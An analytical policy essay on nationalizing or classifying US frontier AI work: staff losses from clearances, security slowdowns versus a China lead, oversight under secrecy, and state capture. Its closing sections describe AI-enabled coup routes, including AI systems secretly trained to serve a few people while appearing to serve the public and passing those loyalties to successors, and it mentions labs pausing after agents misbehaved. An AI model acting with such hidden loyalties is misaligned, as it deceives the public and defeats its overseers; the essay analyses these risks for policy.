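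Some researchers would refuse on principle, but people object much more often than they quit, at least when they believe the work is urgent. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Only about a dozen people resigned. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have quit Los Alamos on moral grounds. He left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no bomb.

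How easily researchers can leave also depends on how many frontier projects remain. If the government cleared one lab's staff and left its competitors alone, unhappy researchers could join a competitor. If it merged all the labs, a researcher who quit would have to give up frontier work or do it abroad. More people would probably stay, but those who left would be more likely to take what they knew out of the country.

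### A thought experiment about coercion

The most detailed account of how a takeover could drive people out is a fictional scenario by jhallard. It extends the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon into one where the government forces the company to remove a model's refusals.

At first nobody quits, but people stop working late, write more formally and document everything to protect themselves, and the new model takes twice as long as it should. Then three or four senior researchers leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on alignment, because their work is the most directly affected and they can afford to leave. Their teams have to reorganize, and colleagues who don't know the systems take over.

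Clearance requirements come after the government has rescued the company financially, and they split the staff into people who may discuss the work with each other and people who may not. Falling share prices then drive out those who came for the money, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

jhallard's slowdown scenario has no data behind it, and it starts with a hostile government and an unwilling company, whereas Aschenbrenner imagined scientists joining willingly because they were frightened of China. The slowdown still seems plausible, because managers can't order someone to have good ideas, and a law that keeps researchers from taking files with them can't make them try.

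jhallard also gives a reason to doubt that researchers will keep this power. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research. If a lab comes to depend on 15 executives overseeing AI systems instead of 200 irreplaceable researchers, it will look more like an ordinary defense contractor, and the government has long experience in managing those.

### How many people would need clearances

The best answer to the fear of mass departures is Nevo's point that few lab staff need direct access to the full weights. He acknowledged to AI Frontiers that most people in that small group wouldn't like the strictest SL5 conditions.

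Clearance requirements could leave a lab with less than half its staff. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, including 1,200 researchers and engineers. If 40 percent of each group are noncitizens who can't get clearances, and one in five citizens refuses or fails the vetting, 48 percent of each group remains. That is 1,440 employees, including 576 researchers and engineers.

| Who must have a clearance | People | Eligible and willing | Places left empty |
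|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,000 | 1,440 | 1,560 |
| All researchers and engineers | 1,200 | 576 | 624 |
| People who know the key details of an important unpublished method | 400 | 192 | 208 |
| People with direct access to the full weights | 50 | 24 | 26 |

The lab loses the same share of covered staff in every row, but the narrowest rule is much easier to manage. It leaves 26 places to fill, and the lab can choose from 552 other researchers and engineers who are eligible and willing. If the rule covers all researchers and engineers, the lab has nobody left to promote and must hire 624 people from outside. These losses depend on the share of staff who are foreign, which no outsider knows. If it were only a quarter, the 624 would fall to 480.

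Nevo's reply works for weights, but algorithmic secrets put the lab in the third row, where filling the vacated positions would take more than half of its other clearable technical staff. The 208 people it removed would still know the methods and would be looking for jobs. With them, a rule that covers only new secrets would be safer than one that shuts them out overnight.

A lab can make vetting less disruptive by using different levels of screening, as the draft SL5 standard does. A proposal in Just Security would give most staff only basic screening and look more closely at the foreign contacts of people who use unreleased models. A lab could start doing this without classifying anything or excluding all foreign staff.

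AI may further reduce the number of people who need clearances if it lets labs employ fewer engineers. In February 2025, insiders told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their labs' code. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing. But one engineer directing AI agents across a whole codebase may see more of its secrets than ten engineers who each wrote one part. Each remaining engineer would then be a more valuable recruit for a spy service, and losing one would do the lab more harm.

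## How much classified-grade security slows research, and when that loses a lead

A lab that keeps every secret can still lose its lead if its security slows research enough. Whether the security is worth the delay depends on how much it slows research, how fast a rival progresses without stealing, and how likely theft is without it.

Nobody has measured how much classified-grade security slows frontier AI research, because no lab is known to have trained a frontier model under it. The evidence consists of informed descriptions of how delays would arise, one good historical study of a different kind of secrecy, and some short voluntary pauses by labs.

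### Where the delay comes from

An air gap cuts researchers off from things they use all day, such as new papers, free software libraries and AI coding tools that run on another company's servers. Someone has to check each paper or library and carry it across. Aschenbrenner also wanted strict limits on outside code, which would make a lab write or review more code itself. According to jhallard, xAI staff reportedly wrote software with Anthropic's Claude until Anthropic cut them off, which suggests that being even a few weeks behind in coding tools can matter at the frontier. A lab with its own leading model could run it inside the air gap and would lose less than xAI did.

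Requiring a second person to approve each job barely delays a training run that lasts months, but it slows small experiments a lot. If a researcher starts eight short experiments a day and each waits half an hour for approval, that adds up to four hours of waiting, although some of it overlaps with other work. AI agents make the problem worse because they can start far more jobs than people can review. A lab could require human approval only when code touches the full weights, but its algorithmic secrets would then be less protected.

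Compartments keep useful information from honest staff as well as from spies, so a team may repeat an experiment that another team has already seen fail. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, held a regular colloquium where scientists from different divisions heard about each other's problems, although General Groves would have preferred to keep them apart. AI labs may need this kind of exchange even more. jhallard describes experiments that succeed for reasons no one can explain, and training runs that disappoint and need careful analysis. The people who could explain a disappointing run may be spread across several compartments.

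An air-gapped model also has no public customers. Labs use their users' preferences and unusual requests to train the next model, and they use the revenue to raise money for more chips. A government could replace the money more easily than the users. A lab might keep selling an older model outside the air gap and bring that model's user data inside, but it would learn less about how people use its newest one.

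Secure buildings and custom chips take years to arrive, but researchers can keep working in the old buildings in the meantime, so the lead shrinks only if they have to stop and wait. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner feared that the United States would reach that point on the verge of superintelligence, and would have to choose between pressing ahead while China stole the results and waiting while its lead shrank. He argued that tightening security gradually would delay research less than a sudden crackdown. He is right if the crackdown stops research for even a few months. Working at 90 percent speed for two years loses 2.4 months of progress, which is less than a three-month halt would lose.

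### Secret patents in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered about 11,200 inventions into secrecy, roughly one in every 25 applications. The inventions included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An inventor could not get a patent while the order lasted, and faced up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. The government lifted most of the orders on November 30, 1945.

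Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that common end date to estimate how secrecy affected later invention. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for about five years, but one from 1945 for only months. Gross compared secret patents with others from the same year and field, and checked whether the difference depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. A simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would mislead because officials had picked the more important inventions to keep secret. The study leaves out Manhattan Project patents, which the mass release did not cover.

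Longer secrecy led to less follow-on invention. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945, which stayed secret for less time, were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference appeared mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so Gross thinks the country lost a generation of follow-on inventions but not the original ones.

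Firms that received many secrecy orders in a field were also more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Patent records can't show whether these firms did less research or just stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they more likely did less research, because small firms reacted most and large firms are usually the ones that switch from patents to trade secrets. At the chemical company Du Pont, almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogs, compared with about 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents.

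The secrecy orders kept the inventions out of print. New technical words from the secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended. But this evidence only covers publication, and spies can pass on secrets that were never published, as Fuchs and Hall did when they gave bomb secrets to Moscow during the same years.

Gross's study mostly measures how secrecy hurt people without access to the secret work. In AI, outsiders already bear much of that harm, since the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances by 2024, according to Aschenbrenner. Of the groups studied, firms with government research contracts most resemble the staff of a national project, and Gross found no detectable loss of follow-on invention for those firms. They could ask permission to share their inventions and had a government customer. That is mildly encouraging for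 a national project, but citations can't show whether the contractors' own scientists worked more slowly.

### The 90 percent argument

Aschenbrenner argued that if strict security slowed research by 10 percent, the United States would still keep 90 percent of its normal progress as an edge over China. He thought this was clearly better than losing it all to Chinese theft. He gave no evidence for the 10 percent figure, which seems to be an example.

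He also thought that no lab would accept the slowdown alone. Over two years, a lab working at 90 percent speed falls 2.4 months behind an otherwise equal competitor. In the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab could therefore easily lose first place by falling 2.4 months behind.

Amodei describes an opposing effect. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work better for safety testing than for security, because I doubt many researchers would choose a lab for measures such as bag searches.

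Anthropic's delay in November is the best recent test of Aschenbrenner's claim about single labs. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. No law required either step. The company's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

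According to a September article by Nolan (2026), Anthropic paused some training for several weeks earlier in the year, and OpenAI for two, after their AI agents misbehaved. So labs will sometimes slow down alone, but these pauses lasted weeks, while SL5 security would slow research for years. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would have spent the six weeks refining finished models anyway, which outsiders can't check.

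Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The two judgments may be compatible, because Amodei was comparing the delay with the gaps between companies' models, while Lifland's group was estimating its effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's other research also continues during the delay.

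Lifland expects a longer delay from another step Anthropic is taking, waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Keeping that rule while AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of the research by a median of about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. All these forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that holding up one large training run slows research much less than keeping the newest AI away from researchers. Strict security could easily keep it from them, for example if each new model needed months of approval before staff could use it inside the air gap.

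### How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 mostly fall between 4 and 12 months. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, 4 months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). In May, CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 about 8 months behind the leading American models. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that the gap might reach 9 months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

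Stating the lead as a single number of months hides large differences between skills. In July the British and American testing institutes had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20. The lead may therefore be larger in hacking, the skill that worries security agencies most, than the general estimates suggest.

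### How much slowdown a lead can absorb

A simple model can test the 90 percent argument. Its numbers are illustrative, though the starting lead is within the range of current estimates. It measures progress in months of work at the speed of unsecured American labs. The United States starts 6 months ahead, and a rival that steals nothing moves at 0.7 of unsecured American speed. If the rival steals everything, the lead shrinks to 2 months, roughly the time the rival needs to put the stolen material to use.

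Now suppose that security stops all theft but slows American labs to a speed *s*. After 24 months:

lead = 6 + 24 × (*s* − 0.7)

If research runs at 0.9 of normal speed, Aschenbrenner's figure, the lead grows to 10.8 months. At 0.5, it shrinks to 1.2 months, less than would remain after a theft. The break-even speed is about 0.53. For comparison, jhallard's fictional lab took twice as long as normal to deliver a model under government coercion, a speed of 0.5.

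| Secured American speed | Theft stopped, rival at 0.7 | Theft stopped, rival at 0.9 | Theft happens anyway, rival at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.8 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 1.2 months | 2 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 months | Rival leads by 3.6 months | 1.2 months |

If a rival's speed is 0.7, the 90 percent argument holds easily. Security could slow research by more than 40 percent and still be better than working at full speed and having everything stolen. A faster rival leaves much less room for slowdown, because at 0.9 the break-even speed rises to about 0.73.

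The last column shows what happens if security slows the work and the theft happens anyway, perhaps through a cleared insider. At a speed of 0.9, the lead is the same 2 months as with no security, but American labs need almost 27 months to do 24 months' work. At 0.5, the theft makes little difference because the rival has already closed most of the gap on its own.

The argument's weakest assumption is that unsecured labs are sure to lose everything. If the chance of theft is only 50 percent, their lead is equally likely to be 13.2 months or 2 months, an average of 7.6 months. To match that, secured labs have to do research at about 77 percent of full speed or faster, even if security stops every theft. Aschenbrenner's 90 percent still meets that threshold, but a 25 percent slowdown doesn't.

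The break-even speed also depends on the length of the period. It equals the rival's own speed minus 4 divided by the number of months, where 4 is the number of months of lead that would be lost to theft. Over four years it is about 0.62, and over longer periods it approaches 0.7. A country can therefore be slower than its rival for a while and still break even, and strict security reduces its lead least if it covers a short, critical period.

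The rival's speed is the hardest number to estimate. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that what matters is how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. It divides Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, built with China's own chips, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and help from American models. Progress on the derived capabilities should slow when American progress does.

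Suppose that 0.5 of the rival's research speed of 0.7 comes from its own work and the other 0.2 rises and falls with American speed. The break-even speed then drops from 0.53 to about 0.42, so security could slow American research more and still be worthwhile. But the rival could respond by trying harder. Forethought expects that centralizing American AI might prompt China to centralize its own, perhaps more quickly and efficiently.

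### Pooled chips and fewer competing ideas

Merging the labs would also change how fast they work, most obviously by speeding them up, because one project could use all their chips. Aschenbrenner thought that added computing power and better methods contributed about equally to progress, and that together they would multiply effective computing power about tenfold a year. At that rate, four equal labs that pooled their chips would have four times as much computing power as each had before, which is worth roughly seven months of progress.

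In the model, those seven months would let a merged project work at a speed of 0.6 for two years and still match separate labs working at 0.9. After that it would fall behind, because the slowdown would continue after the one-time gain from pooling was used up.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because labs use many of their chips to serve customers and the largest lab would gain less than fourfold. SL5's limits on outgoing data may also keep the project from training one model on all the pooled chips, though it could still use them to run more experiments at once.

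Forethought lists several things that could cancel the gain, including more bureaucracy, less innovation and Chinese attempts to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A larger lead might not make the project more careful, because politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it harder to defend a pause.

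The loss of competing ideas could be the larger harm. According to jhallard, a "depressingly large amount" of any lab's success depends on luck, and on bets that compound for years. OpenAI bet early on reasoning models, and in early 2026 it was still strong in math and science as a result. When there are several labs, one can make a bad bet while the others try something else. In a merged project, one group of managers would decide which ideas got chips, and no American competitor could prove them wrong. They could set up rival teams, but those teams would still depend on them for chips, so unpopular ideas would be less likely to be tried.

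## Classification as a barrier to oversight

A merged project would have no American competitor to expose its mistakes, so Congress, the courts, auditors and outside researchers would have to catch them. Classification makes this harder for all four, whoever owns the project.

Private labs already guard trade secrets, and no inspector general can search their files. A classified government project would face official scrutiny that private labs do not, but the public would see much less of its work.

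### What changes when the work becomes secret

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but the executive branch controls much of what they see. If the Pentagon ran the project, the defense secretary could make it a special access program, which has tighter limits than ordinary Top Secret work. The Pentagon normally reports on such programs to the armed services and appropriations committees, but the secretary can waive those reports and tell only the chair and senior minority member of each committee, eight people in all. None of them could hold a public hearing or warn voters. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their own chamber can still punish them.

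Courts hear few cases about secret programs, partly because people who sue must show that the program affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to government wiretapping because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that anyone had listened to them. The government can also withhold evidence under the state secrets privilege. The Court endorsed that privilege in a 1953 case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash, letting the Air Force keep the accident report even from the judge. The declassified report, which a victim's daughter obtained in 2000, described poor maintenance and gave no technical details of the secret equipment on board. Anyone harmed by a classified AI model would face the same obstacles.

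Outside safety researchers would need clearances. METR, a nonprofit that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, could continue only with staff the government approved, and it could not publish its results without permission. Other researchers would then have no way to check those results.

Staff of a classified project would have to submit their writing for review before publishing, even after they left. When Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book without the review the CIA required, the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, although the government didn't claim the book contained classified information. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. Staff of a classified project could sign such a letter, but they could go to prison for revealing classified details.

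Classifying frontier AI development would shrink or end published safety reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which are the models a secret project would mostly build. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. SB 53 lets companies redact whatever national security or federal law requires, so a lab with classified models could comply by publishing very little. States can't regulate the federal government directly, so a project run by federal employees wouldn't be subject to either law.

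Classification has already begun to limit oversight of federal AI review. Forrest thinks the government may never publish the classified benchmarks that determine which models are "covered" under the June 2026 executive order. Keeping them secret would make it harder for developers to tune a model to score just below the threshold, but it would also leave researchers without the evidence they need to challenge where the NSA set it.

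### What Congress knew about the atomic bomb

In 1944 Congress voted $800 million for the atomic bomb under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members knew what it was for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and other officials had asked those members to hide the money and discourage questions. Edmondson found no real debate about the funding in the records of either chamber.

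The historian Barton Bernstein criticized Edmondson's newspaper article on the subject for its errors and for presenting long-known facts as discoveries, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024). The main story still holds up, because much of it is supported by a February 1945 *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945), in which the under secretary of war, Robert Patterson, described his dealings with Congress.

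By early 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost $1.2 billion. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson had told the House subcommittee on military spending about it only "in a general way", and had declined to answer several questions from another subcommittee. The War Department had also refused to let a Senate committee on wasteful spending, led by Harry Truman, visit the plutonium site in Washington State. Truman learned what the project was only after he became president in April 1945.

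Albert Engel, a Republican on the military spending subcommittee, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson met Engel and two colleagues and told them that he himself did not know what the project was. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel later got a tour of the uranium site at Oak Ridge.

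Engel was looking for waste, and the War Department could answer questions about roads without revealing anything secret. Members of Congress outside the small informed group could not ask whether the country should build the weapon. They also had no say over the risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, though the scientists thought that risk was very small. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that the project might not have accepted this risk if its leaders had known how far behind Germany was.

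During the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall told Moscow how the bomb worked. The project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations and became the template for later secret programs, including in how little information Congress received, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014).

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

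After World War II, Congress created a committee with access to nuclear secrets, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine members from each chamber and handled every bill on atomic energy. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb program, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". From 1951 the agency also had to give the committee 30 days' notice before sharing secret nuclear data with other countries, so that Congress could object.

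The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy exercised strong oversight despite the secrecy of the nuclear program. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of whether to copy the committee for intelligence oversight, cites an observer who credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it. When Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, withheld information in the 1950s, the committee fought him until he declined a second term.

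The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy left the rest of Congress dependent on its 18 members. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971, and he was shocked by how close it was to the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's nuclear program.

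The members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shared a mission to expand nuclear power, and they settled many policy questions privately with the executive branch. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it the next year. Secrecy may not have caused the committee's closeness to the industry, since overseers of open industries also get too close to them, but it meant that few outsiders knew enough to contradict the committee. A joint committee on AI could develop the same way if it attracted members who mainly wanted to beat China.

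It would also lack the Joint Committee's power to threaten a "legislative veto", a vote to block an executive decision without the president's signature. The Joint Committee often got its way with this threat, but the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

### The NSA's phone records

The NSA's collection of American phone records shows how secrecy can hide unlawful conduct even when several overseers know about it. After the September 11 attacks, the NSA began gathering the records in bulk, including numbers and call times but not conversations. From 2006, a special court that meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side approved the collection under a counterterrorism law.

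The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court told the NSA to search its bulk phone records only for numbers it had good reason to suspect. In early 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking incoming records daily against a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which only about 1,900 met that standard. A judge on the court wrote that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively," and for months the NSA needed case-by-case approval for searches. The court, which works largely in secret, did act on the violation, but only after the government reported it nearly three years late.

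The intelligence committees also knew about the program. But when Congress renewed the law in 2011, the House committee did not pass on the Justice Department's explanation of the program to other members. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was wrong but couldn't say so without revealing classified information.

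Snowden's leak that June made the program public and gave the American Civil Liberties Union the proof it needed to sue, because one leaked order covered its own phone company. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized bulk collection, and Congress ended it weeks later. By then a federal privacy board had found no investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference.

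### The Moynihan Commission

In the 1990s Congress asked a commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan to study government secrecy. Its 1997 report was unanimous, although its members ranged from the conservative Jesse Helms to the Democrat Lee Hamilton. In its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, the commission accepted that some secrecy saves lives. It described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. The commission found that too much secrecy leaves policymakers poorly informed and keeps citizens from holding the government to account.

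The commission wanted Congress to govern classification by law instead of leaving it to presidents. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it proposed that information stay secret for 10 years unless an agency renewed the decision, and for more than 30 only if disclosure would cause demonstrable harm. Two decades later, in testimony published by Unredacted, a witness who had also testified to the commission told Congress that most of its recommendations had never been carried out. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, was still studying structural reform in 2025.

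A single decision to classify information can affect many documents. In fiscal year 2015, officials made 53,425 decisions to classify new information, and people repeated classified information in new documents or messages about 52.8 million times, according to the National Coalition for History. That is nearly a thousand repetitions for each original decision. The classification system cost more than $18 billion a year, according to the official report for 2017 cited by infoDOCKET. These figures are old and don't measure how much of the secrecy was unnecessary. In an AI project, one decision to classify a training method could cover every log, email and test report that mentioned it, including those a safety researcher would most want to read.

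### Whether classified oversight can work

The examples of the Joint Committee and the 2009 court order suggest that cleared overseers can find problems and force changes. A government project would also have oversight channels that private labs lack, though each has failed at times.

Inspectors general investigate their own agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that they can read agency records, subpoena information and take complaints, and that the Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, with a version of the report made public. But the defense secretary can stop an audit that touches intelligence or military plans, as long as Congress is told. Presidents can also fire inspectors general, and Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that the firings were illegal but did not reinstate anyone. Few people in these offices, or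 at GAO, have the technical knowledge to test an AI lab's safety work.

Congressional committees cleared to see classified material depend on the agencies they oversee for documents. While Senate Intelligence Committee staff were investigating the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects, CIA employees improperly searched computers set aside for the investigation, as the agency's inspector general confirmed in 2014. The committee still published a long summary of its findings that December, several years after the interrogations had ended.

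Complaints made through official channels can reach Congress, as one did in 2019. An intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, and the inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. Trump fired the inspector general in April 2020.

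People who complain also risk their careers. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, took concerns about waste and surveillance to official investigators and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, and he eventually pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. An agency can also suspend a complainant's clearance, which would end their job on a classified project. Since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, courts have mostly refused to review such decisions.

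Federal law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that AI researchers would find this hard to prove when experts disagree about AI's risks. The report suggests protecting anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The existing protection also excludes contractors for the intelligence agencies, so it could cover researchers on a project run by the Energy Department but not one run by the NSA.

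### Which safeguards would survive

Hastings-Woodhouse proposed seven safeguards for a centralized government project, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. Most could operate in secret, but secrecy would exclude the outsiders who make some of them effective.

| Safeguard | Would it survive classification? | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of dangerous abilities, emergency alerts and a channel for dissent | Mostly | Appeals to anyone outside the government |
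| Power for technical staff to halt training | Yes | Public knowledge that a halt had happened |
| A board with legal power to stop training or internal use | Partly | Experts whom the government won't clear |
| Auditors and a separate team to estimate risk | Partly | Outside testers and published findings |
| An office to track rivals and plan for crises | Yes | Independent checks on how close rivals are |
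| Research on verifying treaties | Yes | Little, since it would sit outside the secret project |
| Limits on AI systems that do AI research | Yes | Public debate about where to set them |

The emergency alerts would work just as well if they were classified. They are modeled on CRITIC, a system for sending urgent secret intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for such messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

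Classification would weaken the dissent channel more. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a panel from outside the complainant's chain of command to hear each case, and a stand-in to present it so that the complainant stays anonymous. If only a few dozen people know about a method, their managers could probably guess who had complained about it.

The board matters most, because it could overrule the project's leaders. Its members would be civilian experts, and a supermajority of them would have to approve a model at each checkpoint, starting before training. At each checkpoint, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and so expects pauses. Classification would leave fewer experts to find errors in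 each safety case.

The executive branch could also shape the board by denying clearances to critics. Congress could reduce that risk by giving members access by law, as it did for the Joint Committee. Protecting members from dismissal would be harder. In June 2025, Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for the board.

The office that tracks rivals would need secrecy to do its job, which could make its errors the hardest to catch. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep it separate from the people building the AI so that nobody exaggerates China's progress to justify going faster, but even then only people with access to the intelligence could dispute its estimates.

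Congress could limit these losses by deciding in advance what must stay public. A project could publish its thresholds for stopping, the number of halts and the results of board votes without revealing how it trains its models. Some test results would still need to be secret, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen would itself be dangerous.

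## State capture: the danger of one project under one government

State capture is the use of a public institution by a small group for its own ends. A group that captured the country's only frontier AI project would control what Aschenbrenner expects to be the most powerful military weapon in the world. Boards, inspectors general and published stopping rules restrain a project only while its leaders obey them, and a single national project might become powerful enough for its leaders to ignore them.

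### How a single project would concentrate power

Researchers at competing labs can recognize when a rival's model is behaving suspiciously, which few other people can do, and they gain by exposing it. Forethought expects that merging the labs would remove much of this check, because most of the experts would then work for the project under secrecy rules. Customers who suspected that a model favored its developer could no longer switch to another American one.

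Competition also pushes labs to sell their best models before someone else does. A single project could keep its best model to itself while businesses, courts and opposition parties used weaker ones. Private labs sometimes hold models back too, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release. The next month, the forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argued that the model made some routes to a coup more plausible. Anthropic released a version with extra safeguards in June, but a monopoly would have had less reason to release one so soon.

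Forethought expects every frontier lab to work closely with the government, but the president's time is limited, and a single project would get all the attention that five labs would otherwise share. The project would gain the government's money and legal powers, and the country would have fewer independent centers of power.

Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's analysis, has described three ways that AI could help someone seize power. Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* lists them as singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access:

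- **Singular loyalties:** AI systems in the army or civil service openly obey one leader instead of the law.
- **Secret loyalties:** AI systems appear to serve the public, but someone has trained them to serve a few people when it matters.
- **Exclusive access:** a small group has abilities, such as hacking or military planning, that nobody else can match.

A merger would make secret loyalties easier to hide, since fewer outsiders could test the models. If AI systems also helped train their successors, they could pass those loyalties on. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 percent over the next 30 years. That estimate is a personal judgment about something that has never happened, and it doesn't measure how much a merger would add to the risk.

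Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Officials who dislike an order can also carry it out slowly. A leader who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would not face these refusals or delays. Making the AI reliably do what its user wants would not prevent a coup if the user is the one staging it.

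### Why Forethought thinks a merger would do more harm than good

Forethought could not tell whether a merger would make theft less likely or the race with China less intense. It was fairly confident that a merger would reduce racing between American labs, but thought regulation could do much of that too. Concentration of power was a clear drawback, although its severity depends on how well the project is designed. At worst, power could stay concentrated permanently, because a dictator with the best AI might never lose it.

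The paper acknowledged several ways it could be wrong. The government might be able to secure one project but not several, which would strengthen the security argument considerably. China might lack the chips to respond to an American merger, in which case the American lead would grow. The paper also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who thought that risk much higher might accept more danger of dictatorship for a project that could slow down.

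Forethought disputes the claim that the argument is pointless because rising costs will leave only one lab anyway. If training the best model costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two labs can split the revenue and both make money, but they can't if the market is worth only $150 billion. This example assumes that competition doesn't lower prices, so the market probably has to be worth more than twice the training cost to support two labs. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies.

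Forethought's firmer conclusion was that the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A well-supervised single project could be much better than several badly regulated labs.

### The chain-of-command argument

Aschenbrenner also fears that a few people will seize power, but he expects them to be company executives. In *The Project*, from *Situational Awareness*, he writes that if private labs build superintelligence, their chief executives might be able to "literally coup the US government". They would not need their employees' help, because AI would by then have replaced most of the staff. He worries about employees too, since an unvetted engineer at a lab with poor internal controls could misuse the system unnoticed.

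He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. Democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the armed forces, so he considers leaving superintelligence with companies more radical than putting it under the government.

Aschenbrenner's main argument is that long-lasting institutions deserve more trust than new ones. The American military could already seize power or kill almost every civilian in the country, but laws, courts and generals who would refuse illegal orders have kept it from doing so for more than two centuries. The country also relies on these institutions, not on privately owned nuclear weapons, to keep the government's nuclear arsenal in check.

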